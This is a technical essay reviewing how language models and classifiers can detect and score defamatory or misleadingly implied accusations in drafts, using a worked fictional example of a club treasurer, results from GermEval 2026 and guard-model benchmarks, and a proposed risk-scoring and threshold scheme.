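The benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled them independently, and the researchers kept only those on which both models agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many borderline cases, where an editor most needs help.

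Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that handles images and text, caught 42% of the misleading previews in the test set. After the researchers trained it to compare the two descriptions before deciding, it caught 88%. Its overall accuracy rose from 68% to 86%, matching a model almost 30 times as large. A version trained on the labels without the descriptions caught 75% of the misleading previews. A publisher with labelled examples of implied accusations could try similar training, although nobody appears to have published such a collection.

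The researchers also asked GPT-5 to correct misleading headlines using no more than three extra words. It succeeded in 78% of cases when it could rewrite freely, but only 54% when it had to preserve the original style. Models succeeded in only 17% of cases when they had the verdict that a headline was misleading but not the reason. This is a good reason for a defamation scorer to return the implied accusation and the missing fact along with its score.

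### Adding the omitted fact to the Doran notice

A scorer can combine these methods with the test from *Nichols*. The scorer first writes out the implied accusation, checks whether any source supports it, works out what it depends on, and looks for omitted facts on those points. The scorer then adds the missing facts to the draft and checks whether readers would still draw the damaging conclusion.

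The implied accusation in the notice is "Doran stole $40,000 from the rowing club." Suppose the club has given the scorer its minutes, its accounts and an audit. None of them says that Doran took anything. The next step is to negate the assumptions behind the accusation:

| Assumption | Effect on the accusation if it is false |
|---|---|
| The money disappeared while Doran was treasurer | It loses its main support |
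| Doran had access to the account | It loses its main support |
| She couldn't otherwise have afforded the car | It is weaker |
| She resigned because of the loss | It is weaker |
| The car was her first | No change |

TRACER would keep the first four questions. It makes sense to search for evidence on the first two before the others, because either could undermine the accusation on its own. The answer to the first question is in the audit, which dates the loss to the year before Doran took office.

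The scorer now adds one sentence to the notice: "An audit dated the loss to the year before Doran took office." It shows the old and new versions to separate groups of readers and asks both what they learned about Doran. The groups have to be separate because readers who already suspect her may not read the second version with an open mind. If the readers are models, each one needs a fresh session for the same reason.

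It also helps to test a third version with an irrelevant addition, such as "The club has 80 members." Suppose that 70 of 100 readers of the original infer theft, 68 do so with the irrelevant sentence, and only five do so with the audit. An extra sentence makes little difference by itself, but mentioning the audit removes the accusation. The original notice therefore created a false impression by leaving the audit out.

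The added sentence could lead some readers to suspect instead that Doran knew about the loss and hid it from March to June. The scorer should add that meaning to its list and test it too. Readers may also wonder why the notice mentions a car, so an editor would do better to add the audit and also delete the sentence about the car.

The same steps would give different answers with different records. If a court had convicted Doran of the theft, a source would support the accusation, and the scorer would treat it like an accusation the notice stated outright. If the audit dated the loss to April, adding the audit would strengthen the suspicion. If there were no audit, the scorer would have nothing to add and could report only that no source supports the accusation, which should delay publication.

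### What may not carry over from politics

Nobody seems to have tested these methods on defamatory text, and there are reasons to expect weaker results. Of the 2,000 claims in TRACER's test set, 1,648 contain fewer than 24 words, while a generated profile may run to several hundred words and imply different things about several people. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes a claim has one coherent message, and that real claims may be vague or have several messages.

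The researchers also defined that message as the understanding the speaker *wants* people to have. That definition is reasonable for a politician with a known agenda, but less useful for a language model. For defamation, the instruction should define the message as what an ordinary reader would conclude, whatever the writer wanted.

A half-true rating also doesn't measure damage to reputation. The claim about utility bills is misleading but hardly makes Obama look disgraceful, while a small omission can ruin someone. In 28 of the 50 RADAR errors the researchers reviewed, the system failed to respect a number, date or other limit in the claim. Date errors would be especially serious in the Doran case because her innocence depends on a date.

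### Accusations that no reader would draw

A program that searches for hidden accusations may invent them. In one of the political studies, RADAR called 31 of 93 true claims half-true and another nine false with one of the models tested. The researchers explain that a critic looking for omissions can raise minor objections that change the verdict.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) similarly checks a GPT model's judgments against 2,159 PolitiFact verdicts. The model identified 92% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones. Its average score for how misleading claims were was 0.656 for those PolitiFact had rated true and 0.918 for those it had rated false. Another set of estimates in the paper separated the two groups better, at 0.369 and 0.895. Some of the mostly true claims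 did omit something, so the model may have been partly right to rate them as misleading.

Letting a model reason at length can increase false alarms. In the study of news previews, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless previews, while the version that reasons before answering flagged 32%. The specially trained model flagged 16%. If 50 of every 1,000 previews were misleading, that model would catch 44 and raise 152 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct.

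The quality checks in these studies would not reliably catch an invented accusation. TRACER's dataset required an inferred message to be plausible, but "plausible" meant only that the message did not contradict the claim. "Doran murdered the previous treasurer" doesn't contradict anything in the notice, and it meets two of the other requirements because it is specific and easy to read. Human annotators almost always agreed with the model's plausibility ratings, but they used the same definition.

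The preview study came closer to testing what readers infer. Three annotators judged whether the model's description of each preview matched their own understanding, and it did in 95% of cases. That figure could be too high because the annotators saw the model's description before answering, and a person may find an accusation reasonable even if they would never have thought of it themselves. One annotator saw the Taksim Square preview as part of a major military action and didn't find it misleading, which shows how much prior knowledge can affect the result.

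A better test would start with an open question, such as "What did you learn about Anna Doran?", and count how many people mention theft without prompting. Researchers could then show everyone a list of possible conclusions, including a few that nothing in the notice suggests, such as that Doran drinks too much. If 10% of people agree that the notice implies a drinking problem, a similar result for a conclusion it might actually suggest is probably noise.

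The scorer also needs harmless drafts that closely resemble damaging ones. In one version of the notice, the club might find $40,000 missing and learn the same day that the bank had made an error. In another, the club might spend $40,000 on boats. In both, Doran would still become treasurer, buy a car and resign. A scorer that reports theft in either version is responding to the mention of a treasurer and a sum of money rather than to what the text implies.

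Another check, which can run on every draft, has the scorer identify the passages that led it to the accusation, remove them and read the draft again. If it still reports that Doran stole the money after the passage about the loss is removed, the accusation came from something other than the removed text. Asking about the accusation without showing the draft, as described earlier, can catch the same problem.

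Editors should see those passages too, because a well-written explanation can make a wrong answer convincing. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Detection* that when their debate system misclassified a claim, its explanation could reinforce people's misconceptions even when shown beside an accurate explanation by a human. An editor who reads the notice before the scorer's explanation is more likely to see that the accusation isn't there.

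## How well current classifiers recognise defamatory text

The most detailed recent test of classifiers on defamation uses German tweets, and the best classifier did fairly well. But most of what it found was probably insults like "you idiot", and a publisher has more to fear from an accusation of theft. The guard models that screen chatbots' output often use a definition of defamation that requires the text to be false, which a model can't establish from the text alone.

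### A competition on German tweets

GermEval is a competition in which research teams build programs for the same German-language data. One of the four tasks in the 2026 edition was to detect defamatory offences under sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code, according to the KONVENS conference page *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials*. The previous edition, described in *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* (Felser, Spranger and Siegel, 2025), had no defamation task.

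Section 185 makes it a crime to insult someone, typically with a contemptuous opinion that can't be proved true or false. Section 186 covers telling other people a disparaging fact about someone when its truth can't be established. Section 187 covers spreading a disparaging fact that the speaker knows to be false, and carries the highest penalty of the three. Sections 186 and 187 are much closer than section 185 to what English and American lawyers call defamation.

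The organisers released 3,263 labelled tweets, of which 415 (about 13%) are labelled positive, meaning they fall under one of the three sections. The organisers withheld the labels of another 577 tweets for the final ranking. The tweets come from a right-wing extremist network and date from 2014 to 2016, according to *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* by Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), whose system won the competition.

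### Six yes-or-no decisions

The labels follow a scheme from Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch (2019), in *From legal to technical concept*, which turns German law into a series of yes-or-no questions about the text of a post. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, whose team also entered the competition, describe the questions roughly as follows:

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
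|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the post target a living person or a specific group, such as a company? | Go on | Not punishable |
| 2 | Does it express contempt, or allege failings that could lower the target's standing? | Go on | Not punishable |
| 3 | Is it mainly a value judgment, as opposed to a factual claim? | Go on | Stop, because a court would need evidence |
| 4 | Is it an abusive insult that breaks a taboo only to defame? | Punishable | Go on |
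| 5 | Does it contribute to debate on a topic of public interest? | Usually not punishable | Go on |
| 6 | Is it abusive criticism, meant mainly to offend? | Usually punishable | Not punishable |

"Hale is a filthy parasite" would pass the first three steps, and the result would depend on the last three. One tweet in the data, which translates roughly as "Sick lot!", is labelled negative, presumably because it doesn't identify a specific group. Another, which predicts that journalists of a certain kind will be hanged in the summer, is also labelled negative, although such a threat could break other laws.

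The last three questions balance free speech against a person's honour, and their answers can conflict. A German judge would then weigh all the circumstances, but Zufall and colleagues left that step out of the scheme. Gnadt and colleagues treated undecided cases as not punishable, on the principle that doubt favours the accused. They acknowledge that the opposite choice would suit a tool that only flags posts for human review.

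Splitting the law into small questions makes labelling cheaper because people without legal training can answer them. Zufall and colleagues found that lay annotators were reliable enough when compared with an expert, though they interpreted "disparaging" more leniently. The researchers also found that most posts people considered offensive weren't crimes. In later work on hate speech, Zufall, Kloppenborg and colleagues (2020) found that programs also learned the smaller decisions better than they learned the final verdict directly.

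### What the programs scored

Both teams estimated their results by cross-validation, repeatedly training their program on part of the labelled tweets and testing it on the rest. The competition then scored each entry on the 577 hidden tweets. The figures below are macro-F1, and a dash means there is no hidden-test result.

| Program | Cross-validation | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Nine fine-tuned models voting (Steigerwald and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.83 |
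| Gemma-4 26B with a fixed set of examples | 0.754 | – |
| Gemma-4 E4B, a small model, fine-tuned | 0.741 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4 26B with examples chosen for each tweet | 0.733 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 with six separate steps and examples | 0.716 | – |
| Word-overlap baseline | 0.644 | – |
| GPT-5.5 with section numbers and titles only | 0.440 | – |

All the rows in the table except the first come from Gnadt and colleagues. Fine-tuning means training a model further on labelled examples. The language models that weren't fine-tuned received only a prompt. The baseline finds the training tweet with the most similar words and copies its label, without using a language model.

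A program that labelled every tweet negative would score 0.466, because it would score very high on the larger class and zero on the smaller one. GPT-5.5 scored below this when the prompt gave only the titles of the three sections. EuroLLM 22B, an open European model, scored at most 0.474 in the main experiments but reached 0.663 in a further test with a different mix of examples.

The macro-F1 also conceals a large difference between two programs with almost the same score. Applied to the 3,263 labelled tweets, the reported precision and recall work out to about these numbers:

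| Program | Precision | Recall | Positive tweets found, of 415 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B, prompted | 0.445 | 0.740 | 307 | 383 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, fine-tuned | 0.702 | 0.431 | 179 | 76 |
| Word-overlap baseline | 0.391 | 0.359 | 149 | 232 |

An editor who reads every flagged draft would probably prefer the prompted model, because it misses 108 positive tweets while the fine-tuned model misses 236. A developer building a system that blocks text without review would have more reason to choose the fine-tuned model. Gnadt and colleagues recommend their prompted models only for sorting posts before a person reads them. Precision would be lower for a publisher whose drafts are rarely defamatory.

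### What helped and what didn't

The choice of model mattered most. The best and worst of the four open models that Gnadt and colleagues tested had average scores 0.309 apart across all prompts. Size alone didn't explain the gap, since Gemma-4 E4B, the smallest of the four, had a much higher average than EuroLLM 22B.

Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt raised the average macro-F1 from 0.495 to 0.574. Three of the four models kept improving with up to 32 examples.

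Spelling out the law in the prompt also raised the average, from 0.534 with only the section titles to 0.592 when the researchers asked the six questions one at a time. Gemma-4 26B did better with all six in a single prompt. The benefit may be specific to these offences, because earlier research that Gnadt and colleagues cite found that models judged incitement to hatred better with less legal detail.

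The researchers expected more from retrieval, which picks different examples for each tweet, such as those closest to it in meaning. For Gemma-4 26B, the best retrieval methods averaged 0.709 and random examples averaged 0.696. A fixed set of eight examples did better than either. To choose it, the researchers drew 30 random sets, tried each on 300 tweets and kept the best, which then scored 0.754. Those 300 tweets came from the same labelled data, so the score may be slightly too high.

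Changing the share of positive tweets among the prompt's examples had much the same effect as changing a classification threshold. When that share matched the data instead of being half, precision rose and recall fell for all four models. For EuroLLM 22B, precision rose from 0.188 to 0.451 and recall fell from 0.854 to 0.430. A publisher who copies a prompt with half its examples positive can therefore expect many false alarms.

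Asking the questions separately caused an unexpected problem when Gemma-4 26B was given no examples. For 648 tweets, about a fifth of the total, it returned a request for more information about who the target was instead of a usable answer. Tweets that say only "they" often don't make the target clear. A scorer that reads a whole article should have this problem less often.

All these models had to answer in one word, with reasoning switched off. A model that can reason before answering might do better, although reasoning made many models more literal in the experiments with "some" and "or". GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models exist.

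### Fine-tuning and voting

For defamation, the winning system takes a majority vote of nine fine-tuned models. Three are copies of LLäMmlein-7B, a German-language model, trained on all four competition tasks. The other six are copies of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, trained only on defamation. Three of the Phi-4 copies write their answer as a word, and the other three have an added layer that returns a label directly. The copies within each group of three learned from different parts of the data. Models with different training should make different mistakes, which the majority can correct.

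Steigerwald and colleagues consider this independence of errors the decisive factor. Their own figures suggest that on the defamation task fine-tuning mattered far more than voting. The table gives the average macro-F1 across their five rounds of cross-validation, using the better of two fine-tuning methods:

| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| LLäMmlein-7B, chat version | 0.41 | 0.80 |
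| Ministral 8B | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, 128B | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning almost removed the differences between the models, including the advantage of a 128-billion-parameter model. Voting then added just over one point in cross-validation, bringing the score to about 0.82.

The small Gemma model that Gnadt and colleagues fine-tuned reached only 0.741. Steigerwald and colleagues used larger models, trained them for up to ten rounds instead of three, and added 555 positive tweets written by GPT-5.4. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered, and Steigerwald and colleagues concede the synthetic tweets may have added little.

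The only score reported for the winning entry is its macro-F1. If its F1 on the negative tweets was about 0.95, which would be normal for such a large class, its F1 on the positive ones was roughly 0.71. The hidden test set probably contained only about 73 positive tweets, so one more or one fewer correct answer would change the macro-F1 by about half a point. The winner's nine-point lead over the fine-tuned Gemma model is too large to come from a handful of tweets, but the small differences between the winner's own versions may be due to chance.

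### Accusations of fact

An annotator following the scheme would have to stop at the third question for the sentence "Hale stole $40,000 from the food bank". The sentence targets a living person and damages her reputation, but it is a factual claim, and the annotator can't tell from the tweet alone whether it is true. A court could hear evidence and convict the writer under section 186 or 187.

The two teams gave their models opposite instructions for disparaging factual claims. Gnadt and colleagues state in their prompt that a factual claim is not criminally relevant. Steigerwald and colleagues include disparaging facts that aren't provably true, and knowing falsehoods, among the positive cases in theirs. Neither paper reports how the organisers labelled such claims.

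The data are of little use for studying accusations of theft, whichever label the organisers chose. If such tweets are labelled negative, a model trained on them will learn to let accusations pass. If some are labelled positive, an annotator must have guessed from the wording that the accusation was false. The confusion may also explain part of the benefit of fine-tuning, since a model trained on hundreds of labelled tweets can learn the labelling convention even if its prompt describes it wrongly.

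The published examples are mainly insults. Gnadt and colleagues print the two sets of eight tweets that worked best in their prompts. All eight of the positive tweets contain plain abuse, including one that calls somebody a stupid little boy in need of a clean nappy. Another makes a factual claim, that a person has not produced a verifiable dissertation, but it also calls the person a charlatan and worse. The researchers chose these tweets for how well they improved the model's performance, so they are not a random sample.

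This explanation also fits the success of the word-overlap baseline, which copies the label of the most similar tweet. That method works if the same abusive words keep appearing, and Gnadt and colleagues suspect it did so well because the data is uniform. The notice about Anna Doran, the rowing club treasurer, contains no abusive words. Its most suspicious statement is that the club found $40,000 missing.

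The notice couldn't get a positive label under Gnadt and colleagues' version of the scheme either. An annotator who read each sentence literally would stop at the second question, because nothing in the notice expresses contempt or alleges a failing. An annotator who noticed the implied accusation would stop at the third, because whether someone stole is a matter of fact.

American law protects much of the speech that the scheme covers, and it allows lawsuits over some speech that the scheme leaves out. Calling Hale a parasite is generally an opinion that she could not sue over in the United States, while a false claim that she stole money is a standard case of defamation. An American publisher that used a high-scoring GermEval program to check for defamation might therefore receive warnings about rude but lawful comments and none about the false claim of theft.

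### What guard models mean by defamation

Guard models use a definition much closer to the ordinary legal one. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, reproduces the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Under these categories, a response counts as defamation if it is "both verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person". According to the paper, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and another guard model, PolyGuard, use the same categories.

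The definition differs from the German scheme for most of the drafts a publisher would care about:

| Draft | German scheme, as Gnadt and colleagues apply it | MLCommons definition, as SalamahBench gives it |
|---|---|---|
| "Hale is a filthy parasite" | May be punishable | Not covered, since nobody can verify that it is false |
| "Hale stole $40,000", when a hacker took it | Stops at the third question | Covered, if the evidence is available |
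| The four true sentences about Doran | Not punishable | Covered only if "false" includes what readers infer |
| "Millbrook Foods sells rotten meat", when it doesn't | Stops at the third question | Not covered, since a company is not a living person |

The third row is difficult because every sentence in the notice is true, so a guard model that applies the definition literally should pass it. But the definition doesn't expressly exclude implied meanings, so it could be read to cover a response that conveys something false as a whole. A publisher that wants a guard model to catch such cases should state in the instructions that implied meanings count, if the model accepts custom instructions, and test whether this makes a difference.

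Even when a draft states an accusation outright, a guard model can't tell from the draft alone whether the accusation is "verifiably" false. Without access to documents, the model can rely only on its training data, which may show that a famous politician has no criminal record but will include nothing about the treasurer of a small food bank. It might flag every serious accusation, including true ones, or pass those it can't disprove, and either policy would conflict with the definition. A scorer avoids this problem by estimating how damaging a claim is and checking separately whether a source supports it.

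Abdelnasser and colleagues left out the category "specialized advice", such as medical or legal advice, because existing guard models couldn't reliably determine whether a response contained an adequate disclaimer. They kept defamation, although deciding whether an accusation about a private person is false seems at least as hard.

Unlike a sentence-level classifier, many guard models assess the complete response, so they have a chance of detecting what its sentences imply together. Others assess the text while the chatbot is still writing. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, for example, reassesses the response after each token (a word or part of a word), using everything written so far. When an article clears someone, such a guard may stop the text after "police questioned Hale over the missing $40,000" and before "they have since charged a hacker".

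The category names can also fit defamation poorly. Abdelnasser and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to sort an existing set of harmful prompts, and it put some of them under "Politically Sensitive Topics". Human reviewers found that these consistently belonged under defamation and moved them. The political label may suit a false story about a minister, but it doesn't suit a lie about Hale, which has nothing to do with politics. A publisher that relies on the category label should check how the guard classifies accusations against private people.

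### Tests that begin with a harmful request

SalamahBench measures how often Arabic language models respond harmfully to harmful prompts. It contains 8,270 prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties, for a total of 49,620. Guard models judge the responses directly in Arabic, and the researchers checked these judgments against those of human annotators.

Only one of the six existing Arabic datasets the researchers reviewed covered defamation. Even after combining these with several English collections, they considered the category too small, so they added 100 prompts. GPT-5.6 drafted the prompts with placeholders, and the researchers filled these in and edited the result by hand.

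A test of this kind shows whether a model will help a user defame someone on purpose. The model passes if, for example, it refuses to write an article accusing Hale of theft. But a model could refuse every prompt in SalamahBench and still mistakenly accuse someone when answering an innocent question, as happened when people searched for why the doctor in Aachen had left his post.

However, guard models can check the user's prompt as well as the response, and the prompt can show an intention that isn't apparent in the response. A guard might catch "make people wonder about Hale without accusing her" even if the resulting profile looked neutral. A publisher whose agent writes from instructions could run the guard on those instructions and a scorer on the draft.

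*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 models and puts defamation in the same category as harassment and impersonation.

### Measuring each kind of accusation separately

Neither GermEval nor SalamahBench measures how well a program detects a false implication built from true facts. A publisher therefore needs its own test drafts, and should report results separately for each kind of accusation. An overall figure can look good while the program misses exactly the cases that ordinary classifiers find hardest. Suppose that a test contains 100 drafts that a program ought to flag:

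| Kind of draft | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse without a factual claim | 80 | 72 |
| A false accusation stated outright | 15 | 9 |
| A false accusation implied by true facts | 5 | 0 |

Overall recall is 81%, but the program missed six of the 15 stated accusations and all five implied ones. A publisher that isn't concerned about insults should leave out the first row, which reduces recall to 45% (nine of 20).

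The drafts should come with source documents, so that annotators can go past the third question in the German scheme and record whether a source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Annotators would also need an extra question near the start about what an ordinary reader would conclude, so that an implied accusation gets the same checks as a stated one.

Such a collection might not need to be very large. Phi-4's score rose from 0.67 to 0.81 after training on only 415 real positive tweets, plus the synthetic ones and a much larger number of negative tweets. Implied accusations would probably require more examples, since they have no shared vocabulary of abuse. The test should also use people, organisations and stories that don't appear in the training drafts. Otherwise the program could score well by memorising that the treasurer in one story was innocent.

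## Combining the judgements into a score and a decision

Once a scorer has written out the meanings in a draft, it needs a way to show an editor which of them matter. A simple scheme gives each meaning three numbers and multiplies them:

risk = R × G × U

R is the probability that an ordinary reader takes the meaning from the draft. G is the meaning's gravity on the illustrative scale from 0 to 1. U is the probability that the meaning is false or that the publisher couldn't support it. The draft's score is the highest risk among its meanings. No court or study has validated this formula, and the numbers below are illustrative too.

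For the notice about Anna Doran, suppose again that 70 of 100 readers infer that she stole the rowing club's money, and that only five do once the notice mentions the audit. With samples of that size, the true shares could be as high as about 78% and 11%. A cautious scorer would use those upper limits, which round to 0.8 and 0.1. Theft by a treasurer has a gravity of 0.9. U is also 0.9. No source says that Doran took the money, and the audit dates the loss to the year before she took office, but audits can be wrong.

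| Version of the notice | R | G | U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drafted | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| With the audit's finding added | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

Only R changes. The accusation is as serious and as poorly supported as before, but far fewer readers believe it. The corrected notice might lead some readers to think that Doran knew about the loss and hid it. If one reader in ten thought so, and hiding a loss had a gravity of 0.7, that meaning would score 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.06. The notice would keep its score of 0.08.

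### Why the three numbers stay separate

R comes from readers, G from the scale and U from documents, so a publisher can check each one separately, and an editor who sees all three knows what to fix. The product alone can be the same for very different drafts. Every reader of one draft might conclude that Dana Hale, a treasurer, is bad with figures (1 × 0.3 × 0.9), while three in ten readers of another conclude that she murdered a rival (0.3 × 0.9 × 1). Both drafts score 0.27, but no editor would treat them alike. A publisher may want an extra rule that holds any draft from which even one reader in 20 would infer an unsourced allegation of murder or sexual abuse.

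Adding up the risks would also mislead. Ten mild meanings that score 0.07 each would total 0.70, so a long, harmless profile of Hale would outrank the notice about Doran. A sum also counts overlapping meanings twice, since a reader who thinks Doran stole the money also thinks there are grounds to suspect her. Taking the highest risk has a weakness too, because a draft with five serious accusations can score the same as a draft with one. The editor should therefore see every meaning above the threshold.

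### When multiplying fails

All three numbers have to describe the same proposition. Suppose that 70% of readers conclude only that there are grounds to investigate Hale. If a scorer multiplied this 0.7 by the gravity and falsity scores for theft, it would report 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.57, even though few readers thought the text accused Hale of theft.

The formula also assumes that errors in the three estimates are independent. If a single model supplies all three and each is a fifth too high, the product is 73% too high. The error is worse when the insinuation skews the model's own estimate of U. The model will correctly predict that readers suspect Doran, but it may then rate the theft as likely and set U at 0.3. This lowers the score from 0.65 to about 0.22, so a more convincing insinuation makes the draft look safer.

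Separating the tasks reduces this danger. The simulated readers should receive only the draft, the grader only the proposition, and the fact-checker the proposition and the sources. Using different models may also help if they tend to fail on different texts, as the voters in Steigerwald and colleagues' system do.

U should come from the documents rather than from a model's stated confidence. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared two scores on 958 scientific answers. One was the share of an answer's claims that passed a check against evidence, and the other was the model's stated confidence. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and actual accuracy, was 0.093 for the evidence check and 0.139 for stated confidence. Chemistry is very different from defamation, but the reason for preferring evidence is much the same.

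### Publish, revise or hold

The threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning that the publisher prints a false accusation of the gravest kind and every reader takes it in. Let H be the cost of holding a harmless draft. If the damage is proportional to gravity and to the share of readers who take the meaning, publishing a draft with score S has an expected cost of S × M. Holding it costs H if the draft is harmless, which has a probability of roughly 1 − S. The two costs are equal when S × M = (1 − S) × H, which gives:

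threshold = H / (H + M)

The approximation is exact only when gravity is 1, but the error is small when a miss is much worse than a needless hold.

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless hold, the threshold is 0.10. The original notice about Doran scores well above that threshold and the corrected one just below it. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01 and the scorer would hold both versions. M should include the harm to Doran as well as the publisher's legal bills, and H should include the value a story loses by coming out late as well as the editor's time. Publishers will disagree about these amounts, but writing them down at least shows where they disagree.

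A draft that scores below the threshold goes out. If a draft scores above it, the scorer looks for a revision that the sources support, applies it and scores the new version with fresh readers. If the new score is below the threshold, the revised draft can go out. The scorer should hold the draft for a person if no revision works, if the sources are missing or contradict each other, or if the publisher always wants a person to read that kind of accusation.

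For the original notice, the editor would see something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Revise and score again |
| Score | 0.65 (threshold 0.10) |
| Damaging meaning | Anna Doran stole $40,000 from the rowing club |
| Allegation level | Guilt, implied and not stated |
| Estimates | Readers 0.8, gravity 0.9, false or unsupported 0.9 |
| Passages responsible | Her appointment, the new car, the missing money and her resignation |
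| Sources | No source says who took the money. The audit dates the loss to the year before she took office |
| Signs of endorsement (for courts that require them) | The car has no other obvious purpose in the notice |
| Suggested change | Add the audit's finding and delete the sentence about the car |
| Score with the audit added | 0.08 |

### Choosing a revision

An editor or a program can change the notice in several ways. The reader shares below are invented, but the order of the results is plausible:

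| Revision | R for theft | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the facts: "According to the club's minutes..." | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Cut the sentence about the car | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Lower the allegation level: "The club does not know who took the money" | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Restore the omitted fact about the audit | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Restore the audit and cut the car | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Attribution doesn't help here because readers don't doubt any of the facts in the notice. Under England's repetition rule, it wouldn't help much with an outright accusation either, except where the defence for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings applies. The formula has no term for that defence, so the editor needs to see the attribution alongside the score.

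Cutting an irrelevant detail is the easiest change to automate because it requires no research. But the remaining three sentences still put Doran's appointment just before the discovery of the loss. Lowering the allegation level leaves some readers suspicious rather than convinced, but the publisher would still need facts to justify the suspicion, and the audit undermines those too.

Restoring the audit works best because it removes the reason for suspecting her, and no rewording can substitute for it. It also requires the most from the scorer, which must have the audit and recognise its importance.

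A program allowed to rewrite a draft until the score is low enough will tend to delete criticism of anyone. A publisher can prevent this by allowing additions only from the sources, limiting the number of deletions, and showing an editor any deleted sentence that a source supports.

### How many flags would be right

A threshold that looks sensible for one draft can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms across thousands. In Gnadt and colleagues' main experiments on the German tweets, 12.7% of the tweets were positive, and the best prompted model had a precision of 0.445 and a recall of 0.740. In 10,000 such tweets, 1,270 would be positive, and the model would catch about 940 of them. It would raise about 2,112 flags in total, of which 1,172 would be false alarms. That is a false-alarm rate of about 13.4% among the 8,730 harmless tweets.

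Now suppose that a publisher has 10,000 drafts and only 1% are defamatory:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamatory | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,330 | about 8,570 | 9,900 |

Only 74 of roughly 1,404 flags are correct, or about 5%. At five minutes per flag, an editor would spend around 117 hours reading them all.

The tool needlessly holds about 18 drafts for each defamatory draft it catches, so using it is worthwhile only if the average miss harms the publisher more than 18 times as much as a needless hold. A publisher that considers a miss only nine times as harmful would be better off without the tool.

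A second check on the flagged drafts would help. If it kept 90% of the defamatory drafts and 10% of the harmless ones, the editor would receive about 67 correct flags and 133 false alarms, so about a third of the flags would be right. This assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first.

The estimate also assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate carry over from tweets to the publisher's drafts, which there is little reason to expect. The tweets came from an extremist network, and Gnadt and colleagues warn that their findings are limited to one language, one dataset and one way of labelling. Ordinary business news might produce fewer false alarms than angry tweets, but implied accusations would probably produce more misses.

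A publisher can measure its own false-alarm rate by labelling flagged drafts, but finding misses is much harder. In the table, 26 of the almost 8,600 drafts that passed are defamatory, so a random sample of 500 would contain one or two. Publishers therefore also need to test with drafts written for the purpose.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

The cost calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that language models used as judges are systematically overconfident, and that calibrated scores would let a system send only the uncertain cases to a person.

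A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that a draft is defamatory and y is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the draft is defamatory and 0.81 if it is harmless. The score also depends on how well the scorer separates defamatory drafts from harmless ones, so it is useful to compare the average stated probability with the actual frequency of defamatory drafts too.

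*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state how confident they were. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.103, shared after rounding by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, the worst, by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating a confidence equal to the chance of being right. The questions had definite answers, such as the fifth word of a chapter, so they are easier to mark than a question about what readers will infer.

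An adjustment that improves a model's probabilities on one task can fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked models for the probability that an answer was correct in eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and computer code. They then fitted an adjustment to labels from one task and applied it to another. In the main experiment, with eight small models, a standard adjustment called Platt scaling made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler adjustment fitted to 16 labelled examples from the new task.

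The simpler method, temperature scaling, has a single setting that moves every probability towards or away from 0.5. At a setting of 2, it replaces the odds with their square root, so 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1). The order of the drafts stays the same, and AUC-ROC depends only on that order, so a good AUC-ROC doesn't mean the probabilities are right.

Labelling sixteen random drafts would not be enough for a defamation scorer. If 1% of drafts are defamatory, there is an 85% chance that none of the 16 would be. The publisher would have to label drafts from across the range of scores, then weight them so that each score range counts in its normal proportion.

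The study also casts doubt on the base-rate calculation. One of its methods assumed that only the share of correct answers changed between tasks, much as the calculation assumes that only the share of defamatory drafts changes. That method made the probabilities worse in 49% of cases. Afrin and Shihab found that better probabilities don't guarantee better decisions at a fixed threshold, and they recommend validating every threshold separately.

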